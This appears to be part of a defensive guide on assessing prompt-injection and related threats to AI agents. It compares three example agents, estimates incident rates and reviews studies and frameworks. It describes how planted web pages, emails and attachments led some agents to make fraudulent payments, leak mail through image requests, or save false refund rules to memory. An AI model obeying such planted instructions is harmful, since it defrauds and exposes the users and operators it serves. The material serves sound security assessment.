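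The record of evidence should be detailed, because the same model and prompt can lead to different actions when the agent's memory or a tool's response changes. Baek and colleagues recommend documenting the model version, prompts, tool versions, permissions, starting memory and a trace of each run. They also distinguish three levels of attack success: changing only the model's response; changing the agent's goal, plan or chosen action; and causing a verified change outside the agent. Testing only for the first level gives little evidence about harm. In a test of an email assistant, an odd sentence in a summary would be the first level, a request to send a private file the second, and a file leaving the company the third.

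The operator also needs to repeat the assessment at regular intervals, because attackers can change their methods even when the agent stays the same. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### Three agents compared

The table applies the first three steps to three imaginary agents. The email assistant reads a mailbox, opens attachments and sends messages. The coding agent reads files and web pages as text, runs commands and uses third-party tools. The warehouse robot, which is not a software-only agent, navigates with cameras, gets its jobs from the warehouse's software and uses a vision-language model to plan its next move.

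| Threat | Email assistant | Coding agent | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Applies only if the operator restricts what users may do | Applies only if the operator restricts what users may do | Applies only if workers can instruct it in ordinary language |
| Indirect prompt injection in text | Applies | Applies | Applies only if its job orders contain text from outsiders |
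| Altered image file or deceptive screen | Applies only if it opens images or works from screenshots | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Poisoned training data or backdoored model | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Poisoned memory | Applies only if it saves notes | Applies only if it saves notes | Applies only if it saves notes |
| Attack passed on by another agent | Applies | Applies only if it works with other agents | Applies only if its model reads messages from other robots |
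| Misuse of a legitimate tool | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Malicious tool description | Applies only if it loads outside tools | Applies | Applies only if it loads outside tools |
| Compromised package or update | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Running up the bill | Applies | Applies | Applies only if its operator pays per use |
| Printed sign or altered object | Applies only if it opens photos or scans | Does not apply | Applies |
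| Sound or light aimed at a microphone | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies only if it takes voice commands |
| Stolen or altered computer | Applies | Applies | Applies |

"Applies" means that the design does not rule out the threat, not that an attack is likely. Fifteen of the 39 cells are marked "only if", and the operator can settle most of those by checking how the agent is set up.

Other people's assistants can attack the email assistant by sending it mail, even if its operator never connected it to another agent. The robot has no email or web access, but a customer might be able to get text to its model by typing a delivery note that the warehouse's software copies into the job. Letting the coding agent view screenshots and photographs would change two of its three "does not apply" cells, so that small upgrade would require a new assessment.

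### One row in numbers

For indirect prompt injection against the email assistant, let N be the number of hostile messages it reads each month, s the share that get the model to follow their instructions, and h the share of those successes that lead to harm. The expected number of harmful incidents per month is

N × s × h

Suppose a company's assistants read 300 hostile messages a month, 0.2% of them succeed, and a quarter of the successes cause harm. These inputs are purely illustrative. They give 300 × 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.15 incidents a month, or 1.8 a year. If the success rate is ten times higher, so is the number of incidents:

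| Success rate | Incidents per month | Incidents per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.015 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 0.2% | 0.15 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 2% | 1.5 | 18 | Almost 100% |

The last column assumes that messages succeed or fail independently. If an attacker sends the same message to everyone in the company, the successes will tend to happen together. The average number of incidents per year stays the same, but more years pass without any, and the years that have incidents have more of them.

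A tenfold error in the success rate is quite possible. In two tests described earlier, stronger attacks raised the rate from 11% to 81% and from 0% to 28%. The other inputs are uncertain too. If each of the three could be three times too high or too low, the result could range from one incident every 15 years to about 49 a year. Those extremes require all three errors to go in the same direction, but even a narrower range would be too wide to set a precise budget.

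The estimate is more useful for comparing designs. Suppose the company requires approval before the assistant sends anything, and this lowers h from 25% to 5%. The number of incidents falls by a factor of five, whatever N and s are, as long as requiring approval doesn't change them. The operator should make a separate estimate for each kind of harm, because otherwise a false delivery date and a stolen contract would count the same.

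### How often attackers try

The number of hostile messages or pages is usually the hardest input to find. The largest published measurement, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. Removing false matches, partly by hand, left 9,676 pages with real injections, or about one in 124,000. The paper's larger total of 11,722 includes pages from two search services that were queried specifically for injections, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

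Few of the injections were attempts at theft, and many came from site owners who wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content or to check whether a visitor was a bot.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them output garbage | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
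| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The numbers add up to more than the 15,387 injections confirmed across all sources because some had several purposes.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received a page as plain text, but was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. The structure may help a model recognize, for instance, that a sentence comes from a hidden comment. An operator might therefore be able to reduce successful attacks without changing the model, by changing how the harness presents web pages.

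Google also searched Common Crawl, leaving social media for a separate study. It got a huge number of false positives because research papers and security articles often quote prompt injections. According to SecurityWeek, Google filtered the matches with its Gemini model and human reviewers. Some of the remaining injections were malicious, while others were jokes, useful tips for AI agents, text meant to keep agents away, or attempts to raise a page's search ranking. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that most were experiments or pranks by individual website authors. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but a percentage increase doesn't show how common such pages are.

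An average over the whole web can also mislead, because agents don't visit pages at random. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns that had pushed malicious pages up the search rankings to make agents more likely to find them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one page posed as documentation for a software library and told coding agents to buy a $3 license key. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

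Zscaler tested its own agent on these pages with 26 models, four of which made the fraudulent payment. In the DeBank test, two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake site as legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the fake with the real site. The pages were real, but the payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, so the test does not show that anyone lost money. Four out of 26 models is also not an attack success rate, since a company would normally use one or two particular models.

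Detections by security products suggest faster growth. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, which implies about 0.2% in March. Check Point considers long payloads more typical of attacks that arrive through content or agents, and the headline of its *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* reports a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections. But the company measured length, which is only a rough sign of where a prompt came from, since users can send long malicious prompts themselves.

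Criminals are at least preparing to use indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint found tools for it on sale in underground forums, though it calls them experimental. According to IT Brief New Zealand, they include generators for malicious emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. The same article quotes Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron as saying that most reporting so far had come from research and speculation, not real attacks. In May, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims. The true number is probably higher, because successful attacks may go unnoticed, but nobody has published evidence of how much higher.

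### What detection counts cannot show

A security product detects some real attacks and also flags some harmless material. Let N be the number of attacks, q the share the product catches, B the number of harmless items and w the share of those it wrongly flags. The number of detections is

D = q × N + w × B

D can therefore rise because attackers are more active or because the product has improved or is checking more material. False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts, a million harmless prompts will produce 5,000 false detections. Reporting detections as a share of all prompts, as Check Point does, corrects for the amount of material but not for the other problems.

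Searches for known phrases also miss attacks with unfamiliar wording, and a search of public web pages can't find those in private email. Khodayari and colleagues' rate is therefore better treated as a minimum for the pages they searched than as an estimate for a mailbox.

A detection also doesn't show whether an agent read the text, followed it or did any harm. An average across a security company's customers doesn't show how often attackers will target one particular business. To estimate N for its email assistant, a company could run a filter over several months of its own mail and check a sample by hand, including some messages the filter did not flag. This would miss some attacks, but the result would be more relevant to the company than an average across many businesses.

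### OWASP, MITRE and NIST

Operators can check their list of threats against public frameworks such as MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's work on agents. Baek and colleagues treat both as practical guides to threats, separate from academic research.

| Framework | How it divides the subject | What it helps an operator do |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ten broad risks | Check for a missing kind of threat |
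| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Describe the steps of an attack |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge | Define the attacker in a threat model |

OWASP's ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The list is broader in some ways than the table of three agents above, since a cascading failure can begin with an honest mistake, but it has no separate entry for printed signs or for running up the operator's bill.

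In May 2026, OWASP linked the risks on this list to requirements in AIUC-1, an independently audited standard for AI agents with about fifty requirements. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) explains how an operator can use these links to find the evidence an auditor would accept for each risk. For example, OWASP counts activity logs as a primary control for memory poisoning, which is hard to detect without logs, but only as a secondary control for goal hijacking, where prevention comes first. OWASP warns that the links show "relevance, not sufficiency", so a company can meet every linked requirement and still be vulnerable. The links also go out of date, and Schneider found that one of the linked requirements had already been retired.

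Chu objects that labels based on the type of attack can lead operators to the wrong safeguard. OWASP's older list for language model applications put two incidents under the same label, insecure plugin design. In one, a malicious MCP server secretly copied outgoing email to an outsider. In the other, a project file could make GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code. Checking where a server came from would help with the first incident, and isolating the agent's tools would help with the second. The agentic list has separate entries for supply-chain weaknesses and unexpected code execution, so it would probably separate these two cases. But its goal hijacking entry covers many routes into an agent, and an operator can't tell from the label which one to block.

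### Attacks that cross several components

A component-by-component review can also miss an attack that passes through several parts of a system. Security teams often use a checklist called STRIDE to check whether someone could fake an identity, tamper with data, deny having taken an action, obtain private information, disrupt a service or gain extra privileges. Schneider applies it to an office assistant like the one in the EchoLeak case. Access to the mailbox requires a login, the retrieval system filters its inputs, only authorized people can change the model's instructions, and the tools are on an approved list. Each part seems to pass, yet a stranger's email can still lead to a leak even when every part works as designed.

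Schneider argues that the checklist would reveal the problem if the team applied it to the whole path from the email to the leak. The example illustrates the weakness but doesn't measure how often real reviews miss such attacks.

Checking whole paths takes more work than checking each part separately. An agent with five input channels and four tools has nine parts to review but 20 possible routes from a channel to a tool. If the data can also pass through memory, there are 40. Schneider therefore suggests walking through realistic scenarios first, then drawing attack trees for the most dangerous ones.

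An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into steps, some of them necessary and others alternatives to each other. To steal private mail through the email assistant, a stranger must get the assistant to read the planted text, get it to follow the text, and then get the data out. The data might leave in an email or in a request for an image when the user's software displays the answer. Blocking any of these three steps stops the attack, but blocking the last one requires closing both routes. If emails need approval but images load automatically, the attacker will use images. For each safeguard, Schneider recommends asking what would happen if someone bypassed it, configured it badly or adapted an attack to it.

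The steps of an attack can be weeks apart, which makes the connection between them hard to see. In Chu's hypothetical example, a help-desk agent reads hidden text in a customer's attachment and saves a false rule about refunds to its memory. Six weeks later, the agent follows that rule and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The logs show an ordinary support request and an ordinary refund, so a reviewer would have to connect the two through the agent's memory.

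Chu also proves that a safeguard that examines only one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since such an attack changes nothing the safeguard examines. But many attacks span several layers. For example, a planted email may lead to a tool call, and a limit on permissions can block that call without examining the email.

### What researchers have and have not tested

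The published evidence is uneven, so some rows of an assessment will be based on many experiments and others on almost none. Chu's April 2026 survey sorts its 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells, by seven layers of an agent and by how long an attack takes to take effect, from immediately to long after training. Some papers fit more than one cell, so the grid has 144 entries.

Only nine entries, or 6.3%, concern slow-acting attacks on groups of agents, on the supply chain or on oversight. These topics make up six of the grid's 28 cells, so they would have about 31 entries if the entries were spread evenly. Chu judges these threats to be the most severe but does not measure their severity. The count of nine may overstate the coverage, because two of the entries are mainly about models and are also counted elsewhere in the grid.

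Chu found no published defense for seven cells, three of which contain documented attacks. The survey covers fewer than 20 defense papers, so some gaps may reflect the small sample. Chu sorted the papers without a second person to check the decisions, and the search excluded most conference talks by hackers and reports from companies. The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the count in any one cell.

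The survey's claim that no benchmark covers attacks that persist across sessions is too strong. Baek and colleagues describe AgentLAB, which plants a false memory in one phase and tests whether the agent acts on it in a later one. The memory experiments described earlier did something similar.

Baek and colleagues' September survey looks more closely at how researchers ran their tests. It covers 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials, and 11 benchmarks, most of them from the same studies.

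| What the September survey counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Studies of a single agent | 16 of 22 |
| Studies of several agents | 6 of 22 |
| Studies that tested a defense | 7 of 22 |
| Benchmarks for a single agent | 10 of 11 |

Most of the studies test prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory or attacks through tools. Fewer cover human oversight, governance failures or attacks that last across sessions. Baek and colleagues stress that this describes only the studies they selected. A company may have tested these threats and kept its materials private.

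Results for one group of agents may not apply to another. Baek and colleagues compare two studies that arranged agents in different ways. In one, chains of agents were especially vulnerable to an attacker who altered messages between them, but in the other, chains were among the arrangements that leaked the least private information. Both results can be right because the studies used different attackers and measured different harms. Neither shows that chains are safe or unsafe in general.

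An operator who finds no relevant test for a threat should write "not tested" in the assessment instead of a low success rate. If the possible harm is serious, the operator can test that threat on the actual agent in a sandbox, or remove the tool or permission the attack would need.
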